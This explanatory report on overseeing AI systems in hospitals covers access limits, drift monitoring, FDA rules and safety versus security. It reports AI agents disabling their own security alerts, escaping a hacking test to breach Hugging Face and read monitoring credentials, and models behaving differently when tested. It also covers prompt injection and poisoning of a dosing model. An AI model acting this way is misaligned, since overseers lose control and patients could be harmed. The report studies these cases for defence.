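Even a well-chosen set of permissions tends to grow. The hospital adds access to the laboratory system for one project and to the pharmacy's stock list for another, and nobody removes either. Approvals can build up in the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that some programming agents save a user's approval and reuse it in later tasks, where the same command may have a different effect. Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also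 advise organisations to check their register of agents against the agents actually running, and to audit permission changes for drift.

People also have reasons to grant an agent too much access from the start. At the worst loss rate in Sapien's short tasks, five in 97, a hospital whose agent does 50 tasks a day would have about 500 extra failures in the 200 days it takes for limited access to prevent one wiped database. Limiting access is worthwhile if losing the database is more than 500 times as bad as a failed task, which it surely is. But the staff see two or three failures every day and don't see the deletion that was prevented, so they will keep asking for wider access.

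Suppliers can make narrow access the easy choice. Abdelwahab admits that the quickest way to create a Railway token gave more access than the work needed, and says Railway will make the options clearer. Railway also offers a connection for agents that leaves no token on the user's computer and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. A hospital could let its agent request one extra permission that expires at the end of the day. Someone would have to judge each request, though, so too many requests would bring back approval fatigue.

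## Can continuous validation catch unsafe behaviour in time?

*Continuous validation* means repeatedly checking that a deployed system still meets the requirements of its intended use. It can catch a large, sudden failure within days. A smaller rise in errors may do harm for months before anyone can distinguish it from chance, and a hospital that never learns what happened to its patients may not notice it at all.

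### Why one test before release is not enough

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation*, in the ISO 9000 definition that NIST uses, means confirming with objective evidence that the system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

Dosing software that calculates correctly from every weight it receives would pass verification, but it would fail validation on a ward where clerks often enter pounds instead of kilograms. The validation can also go out of date whenever the patients, staff or drugs change, even if nobody has changed the software and its calculations are still correct.

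The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, observes in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which provide a baseline but cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Generative AI adds another difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), points out that such a system may respond differently each time to the same input, so a correct answer in a test does not guarantee a correct answer on the ward.

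### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model to predict *sepsis*, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers tested it on 27,697 patients at their own hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

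Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests, so at the low end the model did slightly worse than guessing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give one possible reason in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*: the model used antibiotics to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can look accurate by reflecting the doctor's suspicion.

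In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each health system began using the model. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
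| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one beat it at all four sites. But a hospital cannot copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases there, and staff could not know this without a local test.

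The table also makes the alarms look more useful than they would be to a nurse. It counts a patient as correctly flagged if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, even days earlier. Only 2% to 4% of high scores came within four hours of sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not have helped them.

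By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### Drift and silent updates

*Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a model less reliable. The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, but hospitals need different checks for different kinds of change.

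| What changes | Example | How the hospital could notice | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A hospital with a model for adults opens a children's ward | Compare the ages and weights of new patients with the training data | Keep the model away from children until it passes a test on them |
| How often the outcome occurs | An epidemic makes a disease four times as common | Compare the number of predicted cases with the number of actual cases | Recalibrate the probabilities |
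| The relation between inputs and outcome | A new strain of bacteria resists the usual drug, so patients who used to recover no longer do | Check what happened to the patients | Retrain the model |

A change in how common a disease is can do harm even if the disease looks the same as before. Suppose the share of patients who have it rises from 1% to 4%. Everyone's odds of illness rise about fourfold, so a patient to whom a previously well-calibrated model gives a 20% chance of illness now has a chance of about 51%. A hospital that acts only above 50% would send this patient home because it relies on the model's 20% estimate.

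A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is the hardest to detect. Patients' ages, temperatures and test results may look the same as last year's, so a monitor that checks only inputs will not raise an alarm.

The model itself can also change. Many products run on a language model from another company, which may update it without telling the hospital. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. Under an FDA proposal, the language model's developer could file information about the model with the agency, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

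A hospital can check for silent updates by running the same few hundred test cases every night. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results must come from the system or from chance. The hospital can estimate the effect of chance by running the cases several times on a version it knows has not changed. The nightly test will miss an update that affects only patients unlike those in the test set. A contract that fixes the model version is better, because the hospital can then test each new version before switching to it.

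### From background test to rollback

Before a hospital lets a model influence care, it can test the model on the hospital's past records and then run it on current patients without anyone seeing or acting on its predictions. Engineers call this second step *shadow deployment*.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a US group of nine hospitals. They then ran it silently on another 198,494 visits there between March and August 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions.

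Much of that apparent performance came from easy cases. About two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a prediction matters more, the AUC was 0.75. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each real case. The hospitals learned this before nurses received any false alarms.

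Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each week and detected no drift. This is only mildly reassuring, because with about 240 sepsis cases a week, chance alone could move the weekly figure by nearly 0.03, making a small decline hard to see. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted probability became half what it should be.

A background test cannot show how staff will respond to the alarms. To find out, the hospital can release the system in stages, first in one ward, then in several, then everywhere. At each stage, the hospital monitors inputs and outcomes and compares them with limits it set in advance. If it sets the limits only after seeing the results, the people who championed the system will be tempted to explain away bad ones.

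When a result crosses a limit, the hospital can restrict the system to cases it handles well, return to an earlier version or retrain the model. The right choice depends on the cause. Returning to an earlier version will undo a supplier's faulty update, but it will not help if the patients have changed, because the earlier version will be used on the same patients. The hospital has to test a retrained model again before release because it is a new model.

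Somebody also needs the authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI. He urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a device. The person who can override one recommendation may not be the right one to suspend the system across a whole unit, or to decide that it is safe to switch back on.

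### How many errors happen before the alarm?

Suppose 2% of a dosing system's decisions are harmful errors, and after an update the rate doubles to 4%. The hospital checks a random sample of decisions and labels each one as harmful or not. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided test at the 5% level), and an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled (80% *power*). If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of labelled cases it needs is about

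n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 390. The hospital would expect about eight harmful errors among 390 cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13.

If the hospital labels L cases a week and the system makes D decisions a week, the test takes n/L weeks. Meanwhile the number of extra errors is

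n × (p₁ − p₀) × D/L.

If the hospital labels 50 of the system's 1,000 decisions each week, the test takes nearly eight weeks, and the system makes about 160 extra harmful errors in that time. Under the formula, the number of extra errors depends on the share of decisions the hospital checks, so a system that makes ten times as many decisions does no more harm before detection if the hospital also labels ten times as many.

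A *sequential test* reduces the delay by letting the hospital stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The hospital keeps a running score, adding about 34 points for each harmful error, because an error is twice as likely at the new rate as at the old one. It subtracts one point for each harmless decision, because such a decision is only slightly less likely at the new rate. The hospital concludes that the rate has doubled if the score reaches an upper limit, and that it has not doubled if the score reaches a lower limit. With the test's error probabilities the same as before, this takes about 240 cases on average after the rate has doubled.

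| Method | Labelled cases a week | Time to a result | Extra harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of 390 cases | 50 | 7.8 weeks | about 160 |
| Fixed test of 390 cases | 200 | 2 weeks | about 40 |
| Sequential test | 50 | 4.8 weeks on average | about 95 |
| Sequential test | 200 | 1.2 weeks on average | about 25 |

More labelling helps most, but it takes staff time. If a pharmacist needs six minutes per case, 50 cases a week take five hours and 200 take 20. A staged release needs less staff time. On a single ward with 100 decisions a week, the pharmacist could check every decision in ten hours, and the fixed test would end after about four weeks, with only eight extra errors by then.

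These figures apply if the hospital starts counting when the error rate doubles, but it won't know when that is. If it tests successive batches of 390 cases, the change will usually fall partway through a batch, where the earlier, normal cases dilute it. The average delay then grows to nearly ten weeks, during which about 200 extra errors occur. A *cumulative sum chart*, a running score that never falls below zero, would take about seven and a half weeks on average to detect the change, with the same rate of false alarms, roughly one every three years.

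The size of the change matters even more. A fixed test would need only about 36 cases, less than a week's labels, to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10%. It would need about 5,200 cases, or two years' labels, to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%. By then the system would have made more than 500 extra errors, over three times as many as when the rate doubled. Monitoring is therefore best at catching large increases in the error rate, but a small, lasting increase can do more harm in total.

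### Late outcomes, missing outcomes and false alarms

The calculation also assumes that the hospital can tell immediately whether a decision was harmful. Rao and colleagues note that labels for systems in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. If harm takes 30 days to appear, the delay adds about 86 extra errors. A cancer that screening missed may take two years to appear.

Some outcomes stay unknown because of the model's decisions. If a hospital gives biopsies only to patients whom a model flags, it will learn about false alarms but not about the cancers the model missed. It could examine a random sample of the patients whom the model cleared, but in the earlier screening example only about one in 940 cleared patients was ill, so the sample would have to be very large.

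Faster substitutes exist, but they can mislead. The hospital knows every day what share of the system's orders its pharmacists correct. That share falls if the system improves, but also if the pharmacists stop paying attention.

Monitors produce false alarms too. Suppose a hospital tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round of testing. The chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64%, and staff who keep investigating and finding nothing may start to ignore the monitor. The hospital could bring that chance back to about 5% by allowing each measure only a 0.25% chance, but detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% would then take about 780 labelled cases, or nearly 16 weeks at 50 a week. The hospital would do better to keep the sensitive limits for measures of severe harm, where a needless investigation does much less harm than a missed warning, and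 to drop measures that nobody would act on.

### When treatment changes the outcome

When doctors act on a model's prediction, they can change the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 of them along with 320 patients who are not. If nobody acts, the records will show that the model caught 80% of sepsis cases and that 20% of its alarms were right. If doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 40 of them, the records will show 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40. The model will then appear to have caught 67% of cases, with only 10% of its alarms right, and both figures will fall further if doctors prevent sepsis in more of the flagged patients.

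Retraining on these records would be harmful because they list the 40 saved patients as never having had sepsis. The new model would learn to predict low risk for similar patients, just as the pneumonia models learned to treat asthma as protective.

Alarms can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a body-fluid culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. That patient then counts as a sepsis case, and the alarm looks correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed about the same after the new model arrived, which shows no sign of a large effect in either direction. However, the old model had already been raising alarms there, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

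A background test avoids these problems because doctors never see the scores. The scores can still reflect what doctors do, however, so Dutta and colleagues also checked how well the model performed before doctors acted. The AUC for the definition used in training did not fall when they discarded scores that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores that came after the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's performance may therefore come from identifying patients doctors were already worried about.

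After release, the hospital needs a comparison group that does not get the alarms, but withholding them from some patients is hard to justify if the alarms work. A staged release gets around this because the wards still waiting for the system can serve as the comparison. The hospital should choose the order of the wards at random, since otherwise the keenest or best-staffed wards will probably go first.

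### Free text and models that recognise tests

A radiology report is harder to check than a dose, which is either within the safe range or outside it. A report can be wrong in many ways, and two good reports on the same scan may have few sentences in common. Checking reports takes a specialist's time, so researchers are trying to use language models as graders. Pennic (2026) reports in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* that the FDA is paying a company to develop a "jury" of language models that will evaluate AI-written reports on a million exams.

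Even a mediocre jury could speed up detection. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful errors and wrongly flags 5% of good reports. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the jury flags 8% of reports instead of 6.5%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,800 reports instead of 390. But the jury can read all 1,000 reports a week, so it would detect the rise in less than two weeks, after about 36 extra errors instead of 160.

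This works only if the jury's error rates stay the same. An update to the jury could be mistaken for a change in the reports, or could hide a real one. The jury may also share the blind spots of the model that writes the reports, in which case a new kind of error could spread without raising the number of flags. Radiologists would still need to check a random sample of reports, including some that the jury passed.

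Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and so may behave differently in ordinary use. If a model is more careful during tests, both the release test and the nightly test cases will make it look safer than it is, and running the test cases more often would not fix this.

The hospital can make its test cases look like ordinary requests and compare error rates on tests with those on a random sample of real work. A gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model recognises tests, since real cases may be harder. A background test is more difficult to recognise because it uses real patients. An AI agent might still detect that its actions have no effect, for example if it orders a blood test and no result arrives.

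### What the FDA requires

A manufacturer that improves its model every few months would normally have to ask FDA to review many of the changes. US law therefore allows it to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device must remain safe and effective, and the plan must include performance requirements.

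For the dosing system, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model twice a year and release the new version only if it makes at most as many dangerous errors as the old one on a fixed set of cases. A plan that covered only adults would not allow the manufacturer to start selling the system for children. An unannounced update by the supplier of an underlying language model is also hard to cover, because the manufacturer cannot describe in advance a change it doesn't know about.

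FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes FDA as saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months.

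In 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure how well devices perform in use, including what should trigger a closer look. Industry groups replied that the agency should rely on existing quality controls, such as complaint handling and surveillance after sale, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This would spare manufacturers a second set of rules. But complaints, like incident reports, reveal only the errors that somebody notices. Existing controls would be enough only if manufacturers also used them to collect outcomes for cases that nobody complained about.

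In August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is not policy. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper's ideas for monitoring include repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of output and watching for declining performance. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who specialises in device regulation at a law firm, writes that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past and might need new legal powers for some of the monitoring.

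That trade would put patients at risk, because the device would be treating them while the evidence came in. In the dosing example, the trade would be hard to defend with 50 labelled cases a week, and much easier to defend if the first release were small and someone checked every decision. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views on how FDA should proceed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

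FDA is also paying for work on the methods. In December 2026 ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the agency to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management reported that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework, but that Schabacker gave no timetable.

### What NIST found

The report by Rao and colleagues draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. A hospital that tracks only the accuracy of its dosing system covers the first category, but it could miss pharmacists' growing habit of approving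 orders unread, which is a matter of human interaction. Human interaction made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the material in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

The report lists problems and does not recommend particular tests or limits. Participants said that they lacked standards for monitoring, baselines to compare results with and good sets of correct answers. They also struggled to keep up with suppliers' new releases, and some did not know what they should do when monitoring turned up something unusual. Because these are practitioners' views, they are good evidence of what organisations find difficult but weak evidence of how much harm monitoring prevents.

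Privacy limits what organisations can monitor. Detailed logs make it easier to trace an error, but they may contain patients' personal data, which a hospital may not be allowed to share with the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then mistake a fault shared by ten hospitals for an isolated case.

Cost is another obstacle. Workshop participants said some organisations avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and suppliers have little reason to build it unless customers will pay for it. Suppliers would also be paying to find faults in their own products. Hospitals have a stronger interest in finding these faults, but they rarely have access to the model or to other hospitals' results.

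## Why do these measures serve both safety and security, and where do the two conflict?

Human oversight, least privilege and continuous validation serve both safety and security because they can all stop a harmful action before anyone knows whether an error or an attacker caused it. The two aims conflict when a protection against accidents creates a weakness that attackers can exploit, or when a defence against attackers hinders people who need the system to work.

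### Acting on the effect

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of attack on machine-learning systems and six kinds of unintended failure. Some attacks and unintended failures have the same effect. An attacker can add noise to an X-ray so that a model classifies a healthy scan as abnormal, and ordinary noise in an image can also cause the model to misclassify it. A radiologist who rechecks the scan may catch either error.

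In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker sends the system queries or data just as a legitimate user would. A login screen does not stop such an attacker, but limiting what the system can do may still prevent the harm.

Limits of this kind matter especially for language models, because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. A sentence that an outsider plants in an email can therefore work as an instruction, which security engineers call *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully fix this problem and should use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. David C also passes on a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. The rule would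 also limit the damage if the model misread an honest email.

These measures depend on recognising the harmful effect, which is easy when software has to block the deletion of a log but hard when it has to block a dose that is slightly too high for one patient.

### Two requests to clean up the logs

A *firewall* controls the traffic in and out of a network, and its logs help investigators trace a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group that should control it.

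Now suppose a technician with no bad intentions asks the same agent to free disk space for the patch. The agent finds that the firewall logs are the largest files and deletes them. The hospital loses the same evidence as in the insider's case.

| Control | Insider hiding a break-in | Technician freeing disk space |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write to logs | The deletion fails and the evidence survives | The deletion fails, but the disk is still full |
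| A person must approve log deletions | The reviewer can refuse and ask why the insider wants it | The reviewer can have the logs copied elsewhere first |
| A separate monitor reports the attempt | Security staff investigate the insider | IT staff add storage and correct the agent's instructions |

The agencies recommend all three controls. The limit on permissions works equally well in both cases, but the insider can try to get around the review and the monitoring. The insider can make the request look routine and send it when the reviewer is busy. If the monitor reports only deletions of more than 1,000 files, an insider who knows this can delete 900 at a time. A technician has no reason to do any of this, so a hospital that tested its reviewers and monitors only on honest mistakes would overestimate how well they stop insiders.

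Once the hospital has blocked the deletion, the cause matters again. The insider should lose access, while the technician needs another way to free up space, because a full disk could keep the patch from installing or stop the firewall from recording anything new. If the hospital treated every blocked request as an attack, staff would learn to hide their mistakes.

In a case similar to the technician's, an OpenAI agent working on a repair in October 2026 switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent had earlier been told not to send messages in connection with a search of chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. No attacker was involved, but an attacker would also have wanted the alerts switched off.

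### How attacks cause harm and safety flaws help attackers

A security failure can injure people directly. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious examples to the training data at a rate of 8%, which changed the recommended dose by 75% for half of the patients. Other security failures, such as the theft of a copy of the dosing model, do not injure anyone directly.

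Safety flaws can also create security problems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent might disable security updates because they require a restart, which would leave the system vulnerable even though no attacker was involved. Lin and colleagues add that a patch for one weakness may introduce another, which can start a cycle of repairs.

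An incident in July 2026 was both a safety failure and a security failure. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an intruder had accessed some of its internal data and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI announced that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's solution.

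Hugging Face had a security incident by any ordinary standard, yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", which sounds like a safety failure. Lin and colleagues' distinction between safety and security by intent does not handle this case well. Hugging Face did not have to decide which kind of failure it was before responding. It closed the flaws, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines before it knew whose agents were involved.

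### Random failures and adaptive attackers

Engineers can estimate many accident rates from experience. Suppose a combination of inputs that occurs by chance in one order in a million makes the dosing system recommend a fatal dose. A hospital with 10,000 orders a year can expect this about once a century. But Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker who controls what causes such a failure can trigger it every time.

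A test on 30,000 random orders is enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, but it has a 97% chance of missing that combination. It would therefore provide almost no evidence about what an attacker could do.

Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. Let L(d, x) be the harm that a system with design d does when it receives input x. Safety engineers often choose d to minimise the average harm over the inputs the system is likely to meet,

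E[L(d, x)],

while security engineers choose d to minimise the worst harm over all the inputs an attacker could produce,

max L(d, x).

A check that catches accidental errors may not stop a deliberate attack. For example, the hospital could reject any weight that differs by more than 20% from the patient's last recorded weight. This would catch a clerk who enters pounds instead of kilograms, because the number more than doubles. But an intruder who knows the rule could double the weight by raising it 19% four times. The hospital could instead compare each new weight with the one measured at admission, but the intruder would then look for another method.

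The check is still worth having. Qi and colleagues make the same point about training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Determined attackers can get around this training, but it reduces accidental harm, so judging it only by its resistance to attack undervalues it.

Safety engineers cannot rely on averages when a single failure would be catastrophic, so they also plan for the worst case. This is why the dosing system has a ceiling that no recommendation can exceed. A capable AI agent may also search for a way around a barrier as persistently as an attacker does. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. OpenAI's timeline for 8 July records that a service the agents had exploited was rebuilt and that the agents found another way onto the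 internet. For agents like these, a low rate of past accidents is weak evidence of safety, because a new barrier may lead them to search for another route.

### Where safety and security conflict

A hospital pharmacy's lock can be designed to open or stay shut when the power fails. If it opens, staff can escape a fire, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. If it stays shut, the drugs are secure, but staff may be trapped. Builders can avoid the conflict with a door that always opens from the inside and needs a key from the outside.

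If anyone on the hospital network can trigger an infusion pump's emergency stop, a nurse can react quickly to a fault, but an intruder can interrupt a treatment the patient needs. Lin and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit an unprotected shutdown mechanism. A password would keep out some intruders but would delay the nurse. A button on the pump itself is better because the nurse can reach it and a remote attacker cannot.

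Patches create a conflict over timing. Security staff want to close a flaw before attackers use it, while safety staff want to retest the patched system first. Suppose attackers have a 0.4% chance of exploiting the flaw on each day it stays open. Suppose also that an untested patch has a 3% chance of introducing an equally harmful fault, and that testing lowers this chance to 1% after two days and 0.5% after ten.

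| Release | Risk of an attack first | Risk of a faulty patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| After two days | 0.8% | 1% | 1.8% |
| After ten days | 3.9% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Two days of testing is the best choice here. If attackers start using the flaw widely and the daily chance rises to 5%, the total risk after two days would be almost 11%, so the hospital should release the patch at once. The hospital may do better than either option by disconnecting the dosing system from the network during the test, if staff can calculate doses without it.

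Safety and security also conflict over openness. Auditors need to know how a system works and where it fails, but Lin and colleagues note that the same information can help attackers. Qi and colleagues describe a precedent in US discussions about helping other countries protect their nuclear weapons. Safety technology was often easier to share than security technology, which could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. A hospital can let auditors inspect everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish the details of a flaw after repairing it, but until then patients and outside researchers have to trust the auditors.

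Detailed logs help explain both accidents and attacks, and David C suggests that organisations may need to record all of a language model's inputs and outputs. But Qi and colleagues say that a system must keep records of chatbot conversations confidential, and note that the company providing the AI service could itself misuse them. A hospital can limit who reads the logs and replace patients' names with codes. If it also deletes the logs after 30 days, it cannot use them to investigate a cancer that the system missed two years earlier.

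Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. It says this is not an argument against such safeguards, and advises other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an incident. Providers could also verify defenders in advance, although attackers would then try to pass as defenders.

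Safety and security can also conflict within the model itself. *Adversarial training* trains a model on inputs designed to fool it so that it becomes harder to fool, but Qi and colleagues cite evidence that this can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a standard model misreads 1% of ordinary scans and every scan that an attacker alters, while an adversarially trained model misreads 2% of ordinary scans and half of the altered ones. The standard model makes fewer errors unless attackers alter more than about 2% of scans, so a hospital that has never seen an altered scan might choose it. However, a model that is easy to fool may attract attackers.

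### How much do extra layers help?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use several overlapping controls so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Checks often have something in common, however, such as a login, a power supply or a language model. Suppose a shared cause defeats all three checks in 5% of cases, and in the rest their mistakes are unrelated. The share of dangerous actions that gets through is then

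0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as many as before. The table shows how little the hospital would gain by adding or improving checks without dealing with the shared cause.

| Arrangement | Missed out of 10,000 dangerous actions |
|---|---|
| Three checks with no shared cause | 10 |
| Three checks with a 5% shared cause | 510 |
| A fourth check, also defeated by the shared cause | 501 |
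| Three better checks that otherwise miss 5% each | 501 |
| The original three checks, with the shared cause cut to 1% | 110 |

The 5% is hypothetical, but a hospital could look for a shared weakness by planting known errors. If the three checks failed independently, only a few of 1,000 planted errors would get past all of them. If 50 did, the checks would clearly share a weakness. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers and the automatic check had a milder shared weakness.

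Shared causes of failure are much more dangerous when there is an attacker. The 5.1% applies to accidents, which trigger the shared weakness only by chance. An attacker who finds it and can trigger it at will gets through every time. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover their activity, and reading the credentials does not mean that the agents disabled the monitoring. But an intruder who can reach both a system and the credentials of its monitor may be able to defeat two layers with one break-in.

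Unrelated checks still help against attackers, partly because they give defenders more time to respond. If each independent attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But nearly all of those attempts would fail, and David C recommends watching for failed actions because they can reveal an attack early. This helps the hospital only if someone reads the alerts and can shut the attacker out.

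### One team or two?

OpenAI's incident shows why safety and security staff need to share information. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the people who led the response to a July security incident did not see the significance of this. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the security tests then resumed and the agents broke out again. A single team might also have missed the warning, so the case is better evidence for sharing reports than for merging teams.

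Another reason to manage safety and security together is that someone has to settle conflicts between them, such as when to release a patch. If each team is responsible only for its own area, the security team has little reason to wait for safety tests, and the safety team has little reason to hurry. Lin and colleagues want organisations to consider safety and security together from the start of a design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, in which engineers start from the losses they want to prevent, work out which commands could cause them, and then ask how each command could come about. For an overdose, the causes would include both the clerk's mistake and the intruder's changes.

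The main argument for separate safety and security teams is that estimating an error rate from a sample of patients takes different expertise from thinking of a new way to break into a system. Qi and colleagues note that aviation has long separated safety from security: safety rules cover the condition and operation of aircraft, while security measures include screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors.

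Combining safety and security can also lead an organisation to neglect one of them. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are weak evidence of what a company does, but medical devices are a better example. US manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but that duty had not been enough to make them protect devices from attackers. The FDA issued guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

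These are reasons for the safety and security teams to run separate tests but share their reporting, with one person who can settle disagreements between them. In the hospital, pharmacists would sample ordinary orders to estimate how often the dosing system makes a dangerous error, and security staff would try to make it produce one. Both would report to someone with the authority to delay a patch or release it early.

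## How do the measures work together in critical infrastructure?

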